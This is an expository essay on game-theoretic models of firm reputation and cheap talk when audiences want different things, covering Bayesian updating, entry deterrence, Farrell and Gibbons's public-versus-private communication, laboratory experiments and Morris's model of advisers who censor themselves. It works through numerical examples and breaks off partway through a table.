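# Economic models of reputation when audiences hold opposed preferences

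## How a reputation pays and what changes when audiences disagree

In economics, a firm's reputation is the belief that customers, investors and rivals hold about what kind of firm it is. They cannot observe this directly, so they infer it from the firm's past conduct and use it to predict what the firm will do next. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) defines the term in much this way. A firm with a good reputation can sell more or charge more, which gives it a reason to behave well even when nobody can force it to.

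Most models of reputation assume that everyone watching a firm wants the same thing from it, but many firms have audiences that want different things. In an example from *(Good and Bad) Reputation for a Servant of Two Masters* (Bar-Isaac and Deb, 2013), a credit rating agency needs the goodwill of both the companies whose bonds it grades and the investors who rely on the grades. AI developers have a similar problem, since some of the people they depend on reward strict safeguards and others reward looser ones.

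### Hidden types and changing beliefs

In these models, the firm has a fixed trait that it knows and its audience does not, such as its costs or its taste for conflict. This trait is called the firm's type. The audience learns about it through Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The rule reweights the probability of each possible type in proportion to how likely that type was to produce the evidence.

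Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, applies the rule to a seller whose products sometimes fail. Suppose that a good seller's products work 90% of the time and a bad seller's 50%, and that buyers start out thinking the two equally likely. The first product works. The chance of facing a good seller and getting a working product was 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the chance of facing a bad seller and getting one was 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The belief that the seller is good therefore rises to 0.45/0.70, or about 64%. A failure would have cut it to 0.05/0.30, about 17%. If a working product is worth a dollar, buyers will pay 70 cents before the first sale, 76 after a success and 57 after a failure. (With these numbers one failure costs the seller more than twice what one success earns.)

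This seller has no decisions to make. Once it can choose how hard to try, what matters is whether its choices give its type away. In a pooling equilibrium all types act alike and the audience learns nothing about which one it faces. In a separating equilibrium different types act differently and so reveal themselves. (An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour from which nobody gains by departing alone.)

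Cabral works through two cases with opposite results. In the first, buyers suspect that the seller may be an excellent type whose products always work. An ordinary seller then makes an effort to pass for excellent, and it tries harder as its clean record grows because it has more to lose. In the second, buyers suspect that the seller may be a hopeless type whose products never work. One working product proves that the seller is not hopeless, so an ordinary seller then has nothing left to prove and stops trying. Buyers foresee this, so in the simplest version, where an ordinary seller who makes no effort is as bad as a hopeless one, the proof is worth nothing and the seller never tries.

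### When honesty pays

A firm that could cheat has to weigh a gain today against lost trade later. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that the firm puts on the next period's payoff relative to this one's. A patient firm has a δ close to 1.

Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, uses a simple game between a firm and a stream of customers. The firm earns 2 per period if it works hard and customers buy its expensive product. It can slack and earn 3 once, since customers choose before they can see its effort. Suppose that after this they buy only the cheap product, which leaves the firm with 1 per period. Cheating then brings an extra 1 today and costs 1 in every later period. That stream of losses is worth δ/(1 − δ) today, so honesty pays if

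1 ≤ δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 1/2.

When the discount factor δ is 0.9, the trade a firm would lose by cheating is worth 9, so cheating for a gain of 1 would leave it worse off. When δ is 0.4, the lost trade is worth only 0.67, so the firm cheats.

Bad luck makes honesty harder to sustain. In Cabral's version, a working product sells for 1, good work costs the seller e, and a seller who cheats loses all later trade, so honesty requires a δ of at least e. If a share α of well-made products breaks anyway, and buyers leave for good after any breakdown, the requirement rises to δ ≥ e/(1 − α)², because an honest seller will eventually lose its customers by chance and so has less future trade to protect. (Cabral's draft omits the square, apparently by mistake, since the draft's own equations imply it.) With e = 0.6 and one good product in ten breaking, the required δ rises from 0.6 to about 0.74.

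Passing the test makes honesty possible but does not guarantee it. If customers expect the firm to slack, they buy the cheap product whatever it does, so it may as well slack. Mailath notes that once δ reaches 1/2, any average payoff between 1 and 2 is consistent with some equilibrium. The theory so far does not determine which equilibrium to expect.

### What a small doubt can do

Good conduct looks even harder to sustain when the game has a known end. In the last period the firm has no future trade to protect, so it cheats. Everyone knows this, so behaving well in the period before cannot win it future trade, and it cheats then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first.

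*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) solves this problem, although its firm wants a reputation for toughness rather than honesty. A monopolist faces possible rivals one at a time. Compared with giving way to a rival who enters, the monopolist is 1 worse off if it fights and more than 1 better off if the rival stays out. A rival gains 1/2 by entering unopposed and loses 1/2 if the monopolist fights. If everybody knows these payoffs, the monopolist gives way to the last rival, therefore also to the one before, and so on back to the first.

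Kreps and Wilson then suppose that the rivals put a probability of 1 in 10 on the monopolist being one who enjoys fighting. Now nobody enters until three rivals are left, whether the line began with ten or a thousand. Even a monopolist who dislikes fighting would fight the early rivals, since giving way would reveal its type and lead the later rivals to enter. If the probability is only 1 in 1,000, the same formula implies that entry begins when nine rivals are left.

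Milgrom and Roberts independently reached the same conclusion in a model where rivals suspect that the monopolist may be following a fixed rule. They also found that the firm will bear larger losses for its reputation when it has more periods ahead in which to use it and when it discounts them less. In both papers, a "good" reputation benefits the firm but leaves the rivals who stay away worse off, and presumably also the customers who would have liked more competition.

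A commitment type is a player that always takes the same action, whatever the consequences. Levine and Fudenberg (1989) used such types in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* to prove the standard result for one audience. Their benchmark is the payoff a firm would get if it could publicly bind itself in advance to the action of its choice. In Mailath's game, the firm would bind itself to hard work and earn 2. If customers assign any positive probability to the firm being a type that always works hard, then an ordinary firm that is patient enough earns close to 2 in every equilibrium. This rules out the equilibrium in which it slacks forever and earns 1.

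The proof, which Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, sets out step by step, is Bayes' rule again. Let the ordinary firm copy the commitment type and work hard every time. If customers thought hard work unlikely and then observe it, their belief in the commitment type has to jump, because Bayes' rule divides that belief by the probability they had given to hard work. In Mailath's game customers turn down the expensive product only if they put that probability at one half or less, so the belief at least doubles after each refusal. A belief that starts at 1% can double six times, to 64%, but not seven. Copying the commitment type therefore costs the firm at most six bad periods, in which it earns 0, and it earns 2 in all the others. Even if the bad periods all come first, its discounted average is 2δ⁶, which is 1.06 at δ = 0.9 and 1.88 at δ = 0.99. No equilibrium can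 leave the firm with less than it could get by copying. (If nobody randomises, Mailath shows, there is at most one bad period and the floor is 2δ, or 1.8 at δ = 0.9.)

This result concerns the firm's earnings and does not imply that it always behaves well. Wolitzky points out that the firm may earn even more by slacking occasionally, and that these lapses eventually wear away its reputation if customers see only noisy signals of effort. The result also requires customers to believe that a firm committed to honesty could exist. According to Mailath, the suspicion that the firm might be committed to slacking has no comparable effect.

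The theorem also does not require the firm's favourite commitment to be careful or honest. The monopolist's was to fight. Which commitment a firm would choose depends on who pays for what, so a second audience matters.

### Statements that cost nothing

Firms also make claims about themselves. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defines cheap talk as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such talk can be credible but does not generally lead to good outcomes. A patient who describes a pain to a doctor is usually telling the truth, because both want the right treatment. In Farrell's example, a market has room for only one firm, and potential entrants can partly settle who will enter by talking, but never completely if their interests conflict even slightly.

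Talk fails to inform an audience when every type of speaker wants it to believe the same thing. If careful and careless sellers both gain when buyers think their products are safe, both will call them safe, and buyers will learn nothing from the claim. Economists call this outcome babbling, a pooling equilibrium in which the audience ignores all messages and speakers therefore have no reason to choose their words with care. Costly conduct can be more convincing than talk, provided a careless seller would not pay the cost.

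### Adding a second audience

A simple illustration, which is not a published model, shows how a second audience changes the reward for such conduct. A firm may be strict or loose about the safeguards on its product. Let p be the belief, shared by everyone, that it is strict. One audience likes strictness and pays the firm A × p. The other likes looseness and pays B × (1 − p). The firm's income is then

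A × p + B × (1 − p) = B + (A − B) × p.

A firm that moves the belief from 0 to 1 gains A − B. Let strict conduct cost 1 and let A be 5.

| B | Reward for looking strict (A − B) | Reward minus the cost of 1 | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Invests in strictness |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Stops investing |
| 7 | −2 | −3 | Prefers to look loose, even if strictness is free |

The first audience pays the same amount in all three rows. At B = 4.5, the firm would still gain from looking strict, but by less than it costs to act strict. A subsidy of a little over 0.5 would make it choose strictness again. At B = 7, the firm would not act strict even if doing so were free, and a firm that is strict by nature would give up as much as 2 to look loose.

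Conduct rarely moves a belief from 0 to 1, and the payment usually comes later. If being strict today raises the belief by Δp in the next period only, the firm invests when δ × (A − B) × Δp is greater than the cost. Take B = 3 again, so that A − B = 2, with δ = 0.9 and conduct that raises the belief from 0.3 to 0.6. The reward is 0.9 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.54, too little to cover a cost of 1. So a disagreement between audiences that doesn't stop the firm from investing when conduct is fully convincing can stop it when conduct is only weak evidence of type.

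This result depends partly on the straight-line payments, which always make one of the two extreme reputations the most profitable. Real audiences may instead pay only when a firm's reputation is above or below some threshold. Suppose that the first audience pays 5 as long as it thinks the firm is at least 40% likely to be strict, and the second pays 4 as long as it thinks this is at most 60% likely. A firm known to be strict earns 5, a firm known to be loose earns 4, and a firm that both audiences think is 50% likely to be strict earns 9. Bar-Isaac and Deb (2014) make the general point in *What is a good reputation?* that when audiences differ, it is not obvious what a "good" reputation is, and the return to a reputation need not keep rising as the reputation moves in one direction.

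### Reversal, collapse and split conduct

At B = 7, the audiences still learn from the firm's conduct and the firm still responds to them, but the larger payment now comes from those who want looseness. The firm may be doing very well. Economists use the term "bad reputation" for a different outcome, in which concern for its reputation leaves the firm worse off than if it could not build one.

Some of the best-known models of bad reputation have only one audience, so A − B cannot explain them. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes two. In Stephen Morris's model, an adviser's advice becomes uninformative because honest advice can look biased. In Ely and Välimäki's, a mechanic loses all customers because a necessary repair can look like a dishonest one. In both models the audience wants honesty and would pay for it, but the honest action may not be the one that looks honest. *When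 is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) traces the loss of trade to two main conditions. The first is that customers can stay away. The second is that every action that would make them want to come has some chance of looking like a sign of a bad type, which would remain true even if customers were more generous.

A firm can split its conduct only if it has two audiences and each sees something different. With A = 5 and B = 3 as before, a firm that both audiences watch together can earn 5 by looking strict or 3 by looking loose. If it could look strict to the first audience and loose to the second, and both believed what they saw, it would earn 8. But both audiences can work this out, and an audience that expects the firm to put on an act will pay less. This is how a firm serving two audiences in Bar-Isaac and Deb's model can end up worse off than one with no reputation to build.

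## The view that speaking in public keeps a firm honest

A firm that speaks to each audience privately can tell each one what it wants to hear, so neither has good reason to believe it. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that this can change when both audiences hear the same statement, because a lie that helps the firm with one may hurt it more with the other. Telling the truth can then be the firm's best choice, even though nobody can check what it says. In one of the paper's examples, a firm wants bond raters to think it is doing well and its union to think it is doing badly. They would be right to ignore what the firm tells them in private, but may be right to believe what it tells them together.

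### One statement, two listeners

In the model, a sender knows which of two states the world is in, and two receivers do not. Each receiver chooses between two actions and does best when the action matches the state. Neither receiver cares what the other does, but the sender cares about both choices. Let v₁ be the sender's gain when the first receiver chooses the matching action in state 1 rather than the wrong one, and let v₂ be the corresponding gain in state 2. The gains from the second receiver are w₁ and w₂. If any of these is negative, the sender prefers that receiver to choose the wrong action in that state.

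Suppose that the sender talks to the first receiver in private and that the receiver believes every message. In state 1, the truth brings the sender v₁ and a lie brings 0. In state 2, the truth brings v₂ and a lie again brings 0. The sender is therefore honest in both states only if

v₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ ≥ 0.

If only v₂ is negative, the sender will claim to be in state 1 whatever the truth is, and a receiver who sees this coming will ignore the claim. (If both are negative, the sender lies every time. The receiver could respond by reading each message backwards, but then the sender would switch to telling the truth, so that doesn't work either.)

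In public, one message has to serve for both receivers. The truth now brings v₁ + w₁ in state 1 and v₂ + w₂ in state 2, and a lie still brings 0, so honesty requires

v₁ + w₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ + w₂ ≥ 0.

A sender who would be honest with each receiver in private will also be honest in public, because the gain from public honesty is the sum of the gains from honesty with each receiver, and neither is negative. A sender who is honest in public may still lie to one receiver in private, since a large gain from honesty with one receiver can outweigh a small loss from honesty with the other. Farrell and Gibbons sort the possibilities into five cases, illustrated here with made-up payoffs.

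| Case | v₁, v₂ | w₁, w₂ | Sums | Honest in private with | Honest in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 | Both receivers | Yes |
| One-sided discipline | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | 2, 2 | First receiver only | Yes |
| Mutual discipline | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | Neither receiver | Yes |
| Subversion | 1, 1 | −2, −2 | −1, −1 | First receiver only | No |
| No communication | −1, −1 | −2, −2 | −3, −3 | Neither receiver | No |

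In an example of one-sided discipline, a firm knows whether demand will be high or low. If its lender also knows, the firm gets a loan of the right size, which is worth 3 to it. If a rival knows, the rival invests more sensibly and the firm loses 1. The firm would therefore mislead the rival if they spoke privately. But when the lender hears the same message, misleading the rival would save the firm 1 and lose it 3, so the firm tells the truth and the rival learns what it could not have learned in private.

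Changing the amounts is enough to produce subversion. If the right loan is worth 1 and the rival's knowledge costs 2, the firm gains 1 by lying to both, so neither believes it. The lender loses information that the firm would have given it truthfully in private. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that letters of recommendation are private for this reason, since the writer may be less honest if the subject will read the letter. They make the same point about treaty negotiations, which might become mere posturing if they were fully public.

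### Why the stakes must depend on the truth

Mutual discipline is the best case for opposed audiences, because the firm has no credibility with either one alone but is credible when both listen together. In the example of the bond rater and the union, state 1 is the one in which the firm is profitable. With the payoffs in the table, a good rating is worth 3 to a profitable firm and 1 to a struggling one, while low wage demands are worth 1 to a profitable firm and 3 to a struggling one. A profitable firm that publicly claims to be struggling gains 1 on wages and loses 3 on its rating. A struggling firm that claims to be profitable gains 1 on its rating and loses 3 on wages. Both tell the truth because lying would lose them more than it gained.

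Whether speaking in public keeps the firm honest depends on its payoffs changing with the state. Suppose instead that a good rating is worth 3 to the firm and low wage demands are worth 1 in either state. Every firm then wants everyone to think it is profitable, so a public claim is as uninformative as a private one.

The illustration in the last section, in which one audience paid A for a firm that looked strict and the other paid B for a firm that looked loose, has the same problem. Telling the truth rather than lying gains a strict firm A − B and a loose firm B − A. One of these is negative unless A and B are equal, so opposed audiences add nothing to the credibility of what the firm says. For mutual discipline, a strict firm would have to care more than a loose firm about the audience that likes strictness, perhaps because it has more to sell to cautious customers, and a loose firm would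 have to care more than a strict firm about the other audience. Farrell and Gibbons claim only that such a firm, or a politician facing liberal and conservative voters, *may* become credible in public.

Speaking in public also keeps a firm honest only if its audiences tempt it to lie in opposite directions. Li and Peeters (2016), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Strategically Interacting Audiences*, ran an experiment with 216 participants in which an established firm sent one public message about the size of its market to two potential entrants. The firm wanted to keep both out, so it always had a reason to call the market small, and standard theory predicts that its messages will be uninformative. Senders did call the market small somewhat more often when it was small (69% of the time) than when it was large (59%). But the entrants made the efficient entry decisions in only 34% of rounds, compared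 with 32% when there were no messages and 80% when they knew the market's size.

### Keeping both audiences guessing

Even a firm that could be credible in public may prefer not to speak. The receivers always like honest messages at least as much as silence, since information can only help them in this model. With one receiver, the firm does too, because silence leads the receiver to one of the two actions, while a credible firm can bring about either.

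With two receivers, silence can produce a combination of actions that no credible statement could. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss who knows which of two employees will be promoted. If an employee who stays gains 2 when she is promoted and loses 1 when she is not, she will stay as long as she thinks her chance of promotion is above one in three. If the boss says nothing and each employee thinks her chance is one in two, both stay.

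Suppose keeping the winner is worth 3 to the boss and keeping the loser is worth 1. In private, the boss would tell each employee that she is the winner. A public announcement would be credible, because naming the wrong person would keep the loser but lose the winner. This is the mutual discipline case in the notation above, with the payoffs in the table. But the boss does better by saying nothing, which keeps both employees and is worth 4.

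Farrell and Gibbons call a game like this "incoherent", meaning that without any news one receiver acts as if the state were 1 and the other as if it were 2. They prove that a sender in the mutual discipline case may then prefer silence even after learning the true state. A sender who could be honest with each receiver in private never prefers silence. So the firms that would gain the most credibility by speaking in public can also have the best reason to avoid it.

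This affects which outcome to expect, because babbling is always a possible equilibrium. Farrell and Gibbons argue that babbling is unlikely to last in the coherent case, because the sender can point out that it gains from being believed if its claim is true and would lose if the claim were false, and the receivers have no good counterargument. The boss does not want to make that argument. Farrell and Gibbons expect such a sender to refuse to speak in public, though it may be happy to make meaningless statements in private. They add that similar complications arise as soon as receivers have a third action. Many real audiences do have one, such as waiting.

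In the master's thesis *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, McLean (2008) examines what a listener should infer when someone says in private what they could have said in public. McLean finds that a sender with at least three possible types can sometimes do better by choosing between public and private talk after learning the truth.

### More than two states

With two states and no randomising, a sender reveals either everything or nothing. Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, let the state be any number between 0 and 1, all equally likely. The sender wants both receivers to choose an action equal to the state. Each receiver wants an action that differs from the state by a fixed amount, its bias, which can be positive or negative. In their main examples, everyone's loss is the square of the distance from what they want. A receiver who listens alone can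 then learn something only if its bias is less than 1/4 in either direction. In public, the sender behaves as if it faced one receiver whose bias is the average of the two.

If the biases are −1/2 and 1/2, the sender can tell neither receiver anything in private. In public the average bias is 0 and the sender can reveal the state exactly. Suppose that both receivers believe the sender and it overstates the state by Δ. Their actions then miss what the sender wants by Δ − 1/2 and Δ + 1/2, so its loss is

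(Δ − 1/2)² + (Δ + 1/2)² = 2Δ² + 1/2,

which is smallest when Δ = 0. Any exaggeration that moves one receiver closer to the sender's ideal moves the other further away, and squaring makes the second effect larger. Honesty leaves the sender with a loss of 1/2, compared with an average of 2/3 if both receivers learn nothing, so it also gains from being credible.

The receivers' biases have to offset each other fairly well. With biases of 0 and 1/2, the average is 1/4 and public talk reveals nothing, although the sender could have told the unbiased receiver everything in private. Goltsman and Pavlov also give a formula that uses a weighted average for a sender that cares about the receivers unequally. Applied to biases of −1/2 and 1/2, it implies that public talk reveals nothing once one audience matters three times as much to the sender as the other. In this model, opposed audiences discipline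 a firm if its own position is near the middle and it needs both of them.

A sender can sometimes do better still by combining public and private messages. In one of Goltsman and Pavlov's examples, one receiver has no bias and the other has a bias of 1/4. The sender announces publicly whether the state is above or below about 0.73. If it is above, the sender then tells the unbiased receiver the exact state in private. If it is below, the sender says nothing more. The sender's average loss is 0.129, compared with 0.135 for the best public messages alone and 0.146 for the best private ones.

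The public announcement stays honest only if the sender sometimes withholds information even from the receiver with whom it has no disagreement. If the sender always told this receiver everything afterwards, the announcement would matter only to the biased receiver, and the sender would go back to misleading that one.

In these models each receiver decides separately. *Going Public* (2026) studies audiences that decide collectively and finds that private talk loses its advantage there, so public communication is never worse.

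### Costly signals and proof

Firms also reveal information through choices that directly affect their finances. Farrell and Gibbons discuss the accounting rules that American firms used during the inflation of the 1970s. Many firms kept a method of valuing inventory that raised their reported profits, even though it probably raised their taxes too. This puzzled economists, but it makes more sense if the firms cared about impressing the stock market as well as about their taxes. Such reporting is not cheap talk, because a firm's tax depends directly on the profit it reports.

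A company's debt can also be a signal to two audiences. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (2024) considers a firm that buys back its debt after learning its prospects. If the firm appears weak, its creditors may sell cheaply, but its competitor may become more aggressive. Appearing strong may deter the competitor but raise the price of the debt.

These opposite temptations need not bring out the truth, though they can with cheap talk. Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988), in *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, studied a firm whose financing contract is visible to both investors and a competitor. They found that the reasonable equilibria are those that maximise the firm's expected gross profit, averaged over everything it might turn out to know. That profit depends on what the competitor does after seeing the contract. If informing the competitor would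 lower profit on average, strong and weak firms choose the same contract, and investors learn nothing from it either. Earlier work on such signals had concentrated on separating equilibria, but in this model it is often the case that all the reasonable equilibria are pooling.

The results also change when the sender can prove its claims, as a firm might do by opening its books. Koessler (2008) studies this case in *Lobbying with two audiences* and finds that mutual discipline disappears and the opposite, which he calls mutual subversion, becomes possible. Under mutual subversion, the sender reveals everything to each audience in private but not to both in public.

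The example of the bond rater and the union shows roughly why. A profitable firm will gladly open its books to the rater, so the rater can treat closed books as a sign of trouble. The union can likewise treat closed books as a sign of profit, because a struggling firm would gladly open them to the union. Both audiences therefore learn the truth in private, and public disclosure adds nothing.

Now suppose that each firm has more to lose than to gain by opening its books to both at once. Say that a profitable firm gains 1 on its rating and loses 3 on wages, and a struggling firm gains 1 on wages and loses 3 on its rating. If both audiences read closed books as a sign of trouble, the profitable firm keeps them closed. If both read them as a sign of profit, the struggling firm does. Full disclosure can therefore break down in public, and Koessler shows that in such cases the sender is always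 better off there than in private. (McLean finds that a form of mutual subversion can arise without any proof once the sender has three possible types.)

The case for public statements is strongest when nobody can verify the firm's claims. If the firm can prove them, an audience may learn more by asking to see the evidence in private.

### Students as senders and receivers

Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested the two-state model on 48 Princeton students in four sessions. A computer tossed a coin and showed the result to the sender, who sent the message "Heads" or "Tails". Receivers saw only the message and chose an action. Each student first played 18 rounds in pairs, covering six games. They then played 20 rounds in groups of three, covering five games in which the sender had to send one message to both receivers. Each of these games combined two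 of the earlier ones to test how adding a second receiver changed behavior.

A message counts as truthful if it matches the coin, and a receiver counts as trusting if they choose the action that would be best if the message were true. The rates of truthful messages and trusting receivers should both be 100% where the theory predicts honest communication and 50% where it predicts babbling.

| Two-receiver game | Truthful in private, with receiver 1 / receiver 2 | Truthful in public | Trust of receiver 1, private → public | Trust of receiver 2, private → public |
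|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 97% / 96% | 100% | 97% → 98% | 97% → 97% |
| One-sided discipline | 96% / 72% | 92% | 97% → 97% | 56% → 17% |
| Mutual discipline | 43% / 63% | 94% | 81% → 95% | 85% → 92% |
| Subversion | 97% / 72% | 80% | 97% → 22% | 56% → 69% |
| No communication | 72% / 63% | 56% | 56% → 55% | 57% → 70% |

Comparing each public game with its two private parts gives ten comparisons. In all ten, senders' truthfulness rose or fell significantly where predicted and did not change significantly elsewhere. In the mutual discipline game, the same students who told the truth about half the time in private did so 94% of the time when both receivers were listening.

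Subversion was much weaker than the theory predicts. Messages should have been no more accurate than chance, but 80% were still true. Some students may have disliked lying. In the two-receiver games, 38% of students who played the sender told the truth more than 80% of the time even when they had a reason to lie.

Receivers changed as predicted in eight of the ten comparisons. In one of the exceptions, trust rose from 85% to 92%, which was not statistically significant. The other was the second receiver in the one-sided discipline game, who should have trusted the sender completely but did so only 17% of the time. Battaglini and Makarov think these receivers focused on their own conflict with the sender and ignored the other receiver, whose presence was keeping the sender honest.

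That can only be part of the explanation. With the same conflict but no other receiver, trust was 56%, so most of these students acted as if the message were false, which is worse than ignoring it, when 92% of messages were true. The first receiver in the subversion game made a similar mistake, trusting the message 22% of the time although four in five were true.

Mistakes became less common over the 20 rounds, and they fell fastest in the games where a receiver's own conflict with the sender was a misleading guide to the sender's overall incentives. This is encouraging for the theory, but the students had advantages that real audiences lack. They knew what the sender stood to gain from each receiver, and they learned after every round whether the message had been true. A union that hears a firm's public statement, for example, has to guess how much the firm cares about its bond rating.

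In an experiment reported in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues (2013) also found that public messages discipline senders, but much more weakly than the theory predicts. They attribute the weaker effect to people thinking fewer steps ahead when a second receiver complicates the game.

### Honest statements and careful conduct

The sender in these models describes a fact that it cannot change. A firm that publicly admits to being careless counts as honest, and nothing in the model gives it a reason to become careful. Farrell and Gibbons also leave out reputation, which they note might lead a sender to tell the truth against its short-term interest. Battaglini and Makarov reshuffled partners and roles after every round, so none of the students in their experiment could build a record.

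A firm that operates for longer has to live up to its statements, and its audiences may see different parts of what it does. An AI developer, for example, can make one public commitment to safety and still argue for something else in private meetings. Safeguards also cost money, and a firm that would gain nothing by lying about them may still gain by spending less on them.

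## The view that fear of looking biased silences honest advisers

Farrell and Gibbons assume that audiences know what a speaker wants and are unsure only about the facts. Real audiences are often unsure about the speaker too, so they treat a statement as evidence about both. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, shows that this can silence an adviser who wants exactly what her listener wants. If her honest advice sounds like a biased adviser's, giving it may lead him to ignore her later. If she cares enough about later decisions, she hides what she knows, and he learns to disregard what she says.

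Morris's main example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. Racists oppose affirmative action too, so if she reports her conclusion, the policy maker will think it more likely that she is a racist and will give less weight to her advice on other subjects. A Cold War analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba, but did not want to seem soft on communism, had the same problem.

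### The argument before the model

In *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse*, Loury (1994) had already made a similar argument without a formal model. Suppose a community shuns anyone who speaks offensively, and the people most faithful to its values are mostly also those who most want to stay in good standing. Someone who speaks offensively anyway is then more likely than average to reject those values, because the faithful have more to lose.

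This suspicion can reinforce itself. In a hypothetical community of 100 people, 90 are faithful to its values and 10 are not. At first, 9 of the faithful and 8 of the others are willing to say a certain offensive thing, so 47% of those who say it reject the community's values. Some of the faithful notice this and stop. If only 2 of them still speak, the share rises to 80%, which gives those 2 more reason to stop. Loury compares this to bad money driving out good. Moderates keep their opinions to themselves, and public debate becomes more polarised than public opinion.

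Loury's best-known case doesn't quite fit the theory. Philipp Jenninger, the president of the West German parliament, resigned in 1988 after a speech on the fiftieth anniversary of Kristallnacht in which he described how ordinary Germans had admired Hitler's successes. Nobody accused Jenninger of antisemitism, so his listeners can hardly have been inferring his type. Loury suggests that some of them wanted to punish him anyway, to keep real neo-Nazis from feeling freer to speak.

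Loury assumes that the community punishes offensive speakers. Morris's adviser faces no such punishment and cares what people think of her only because she wants them to take her advice.

### Two periods of advice

In Morris's model, a listener makes one decision in each of two periods. He chooses a number a and loses (a − state)², where the state of the world is equally likely to be 0 or 1. His best choice is therefore the probability he puts on state 1, which is 0.5 if he knows nothing else.

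The adviser sees a signal that is correct with probability γ, which lies between 1/2 and 1. She then says "0" or "1". With probability λ she is good, meaning she shares the listener's aims. Otherwise she is bad, and wants the decision a to be as high as possible whatever the state. A bad financial adviser, for instance, might recommend a stock she wants to sell. After the decision, everyone learns the state and the listener revises λ, the adviser's reputation. The same two people then play again with a new state and a new signal.

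In the second period the adviser has no reputation left to protect. A good one reports her signal and a bad one says 1. (Babbling is also possible, but if they expected that, a reputation would be worth nothing in the first period.) Only a good adviser says 0, so the listener responds to a 0 by choosing 1 − γ. A 1 may come from either type, and he responds to it by choosing

(1 − λ + λγ)/(2 − λ).

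If γ is 3/4, the decision maker responds to a report of 1 by choosing 0.75 when he is sure the adviser is good, 0.58 when he thinks the two types equally likely, and 0.5 when he is sure she is bad. Both types therefore want a good reputation in the second period, because it makes a report of 1 more persuasive.

If a good adviser is also honest in the first period, a bad one cannot be. If she were, saying 1 would reveal nothing about her type and so would not harm her reputation, and she would say 1 every time. In equilibrium, the bad adviser says 1 whenever she sees 1, and with some probability ν when she sees 0.

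Let the initial reputation be 1/2 and let ν be 1/2. When the true state is 1, a good adviser says 1 with probability 0.75. A bad one does so with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. By Bayes' rule, an adviser who says 1 and turns out to be right has a reputation of

(0.5 × 0.75)/(0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.875) ≈ 0.46.

| What she says | What turns out to be true | Her reputation, starting from 0.50 |
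|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.67 |

Saying 1 damages an adviser's reputation even when it is correct, though less than when it is wrong. An adviser who correctly says 1 ends up with a worse reputation than one who wrongly says 0.

Morris's Proposition 1 extends this to every equilibrium in which the listener learns anything. A good adviser who sees 0 always says 0, and one who sees 1 says 1 at least sometimes. A bad adviser says 1 more often than a good one. Saying 0 therefore raises an adviser's reputation and saying 1 lowers it, whichever state turns out to be true.

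### Why trying to look good ends in babbling

A good adviser who sees 0 can tell the truth and help her reputation at the same time, but one who sees 1 has to choose between a better decision now and more influence later.

With the numbers above, the listener chooses 0.65 after a truthful 1 and 0.25 after a false 0. Morris's formulas imply that the truth reduces his expected loss by 0.24. The better reputation she would gain from the false 0 reduces his expected loss in the second period by only about 0.009. So she lies only if the second decision matters to her more than about 26 times as much as the first. The threshold falls to about 12 if bad advisers always say 1, since a 0 then proves that she is good.

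These are lopsided stakes. They are less strange if the second period stands for the rest of a career, but they suggest that a good adviser would not hide an important finding just to protect her influence over one similar decision. (An adviser who also fears for her job or her friendships might hide it much sooner. Morris notes that the first-period results hold whatever the reason for caring about reputation.)

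Morris states in Proposition 2 that the adviser conveys no information in the first period if the second is important enough. This is surprising, because when good conduct is hard to copy, a stronger wish to prove one's quality usually makes good types easier to tell from bad.

An adviser's false 0 harms the listener only if he believes it, so each one does less harm when she lies more often. Suppose there are no bad advisers. If the listener expects a good adviser to report every 1 she sees, a false 0 moves his belief to 0.25 when it should be 0.75, and raises his expected loss by 0.25. If he expects her to report only one in five of the 1s she sees, he gives a 0 less weight. His belief then moves only to 0.47, and a false 0 raises his expected loss by only 0.08.

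Bad advisers then change their behaviour. When good advisers rarely say 1, anyone who says it looks like a bad adviser and persuades nobody, so a bad adviser may as well say 0. Once both types say the same things, the listener can't tell them apart, and good advisers have given up their influence without improving their reputations. Morris adds that this would not happen if the listener let the adviser make the decision, because a good adviser could then choose an action so low that a bad one would not want to copy it.

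Morris points out that the model guarantees babbling only when the current decision is relatively unimportant, which is when babbling does the least harm. A longer relationship has mixed effects. A patient adviser values her reputation more, but she would eventually earn a good one by being honest, so lying only earns it sooner. Morris gives an example in which even an extremely patient good adviser would not always tell the truth, though this result does not hold with the squared losses used here.

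The listener knows that advisers avoid saying 1 and allows for it. His average choice is therefore 0.5 in every equilibrium, and the loss of information does not shift it towards 0.

### Is the listener better off not keeping track?

Morris separates three effects of concern for reputation, two of them beneficial. The discipline effect is that a bad adviser sometimes tells the truth to look good. The sorting effect is that the listener learns which type of adviser he has and can weigh later advice accordingly. The political correctness effect is the harm done when a good adviser lies.

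The comparison is with a listener who learns nothing about the adviser's type from the first period, perhaps because he is new and cannot see what happened. The numbers below are the listener's expected losses, calculated from Morris's formulas with the same values as before. If he gets no information, his expected loss is 0.25.

| | First decision | Second decision |
|---|---|---|
| Listener does not track reputation | 0.229 | 0.229 |
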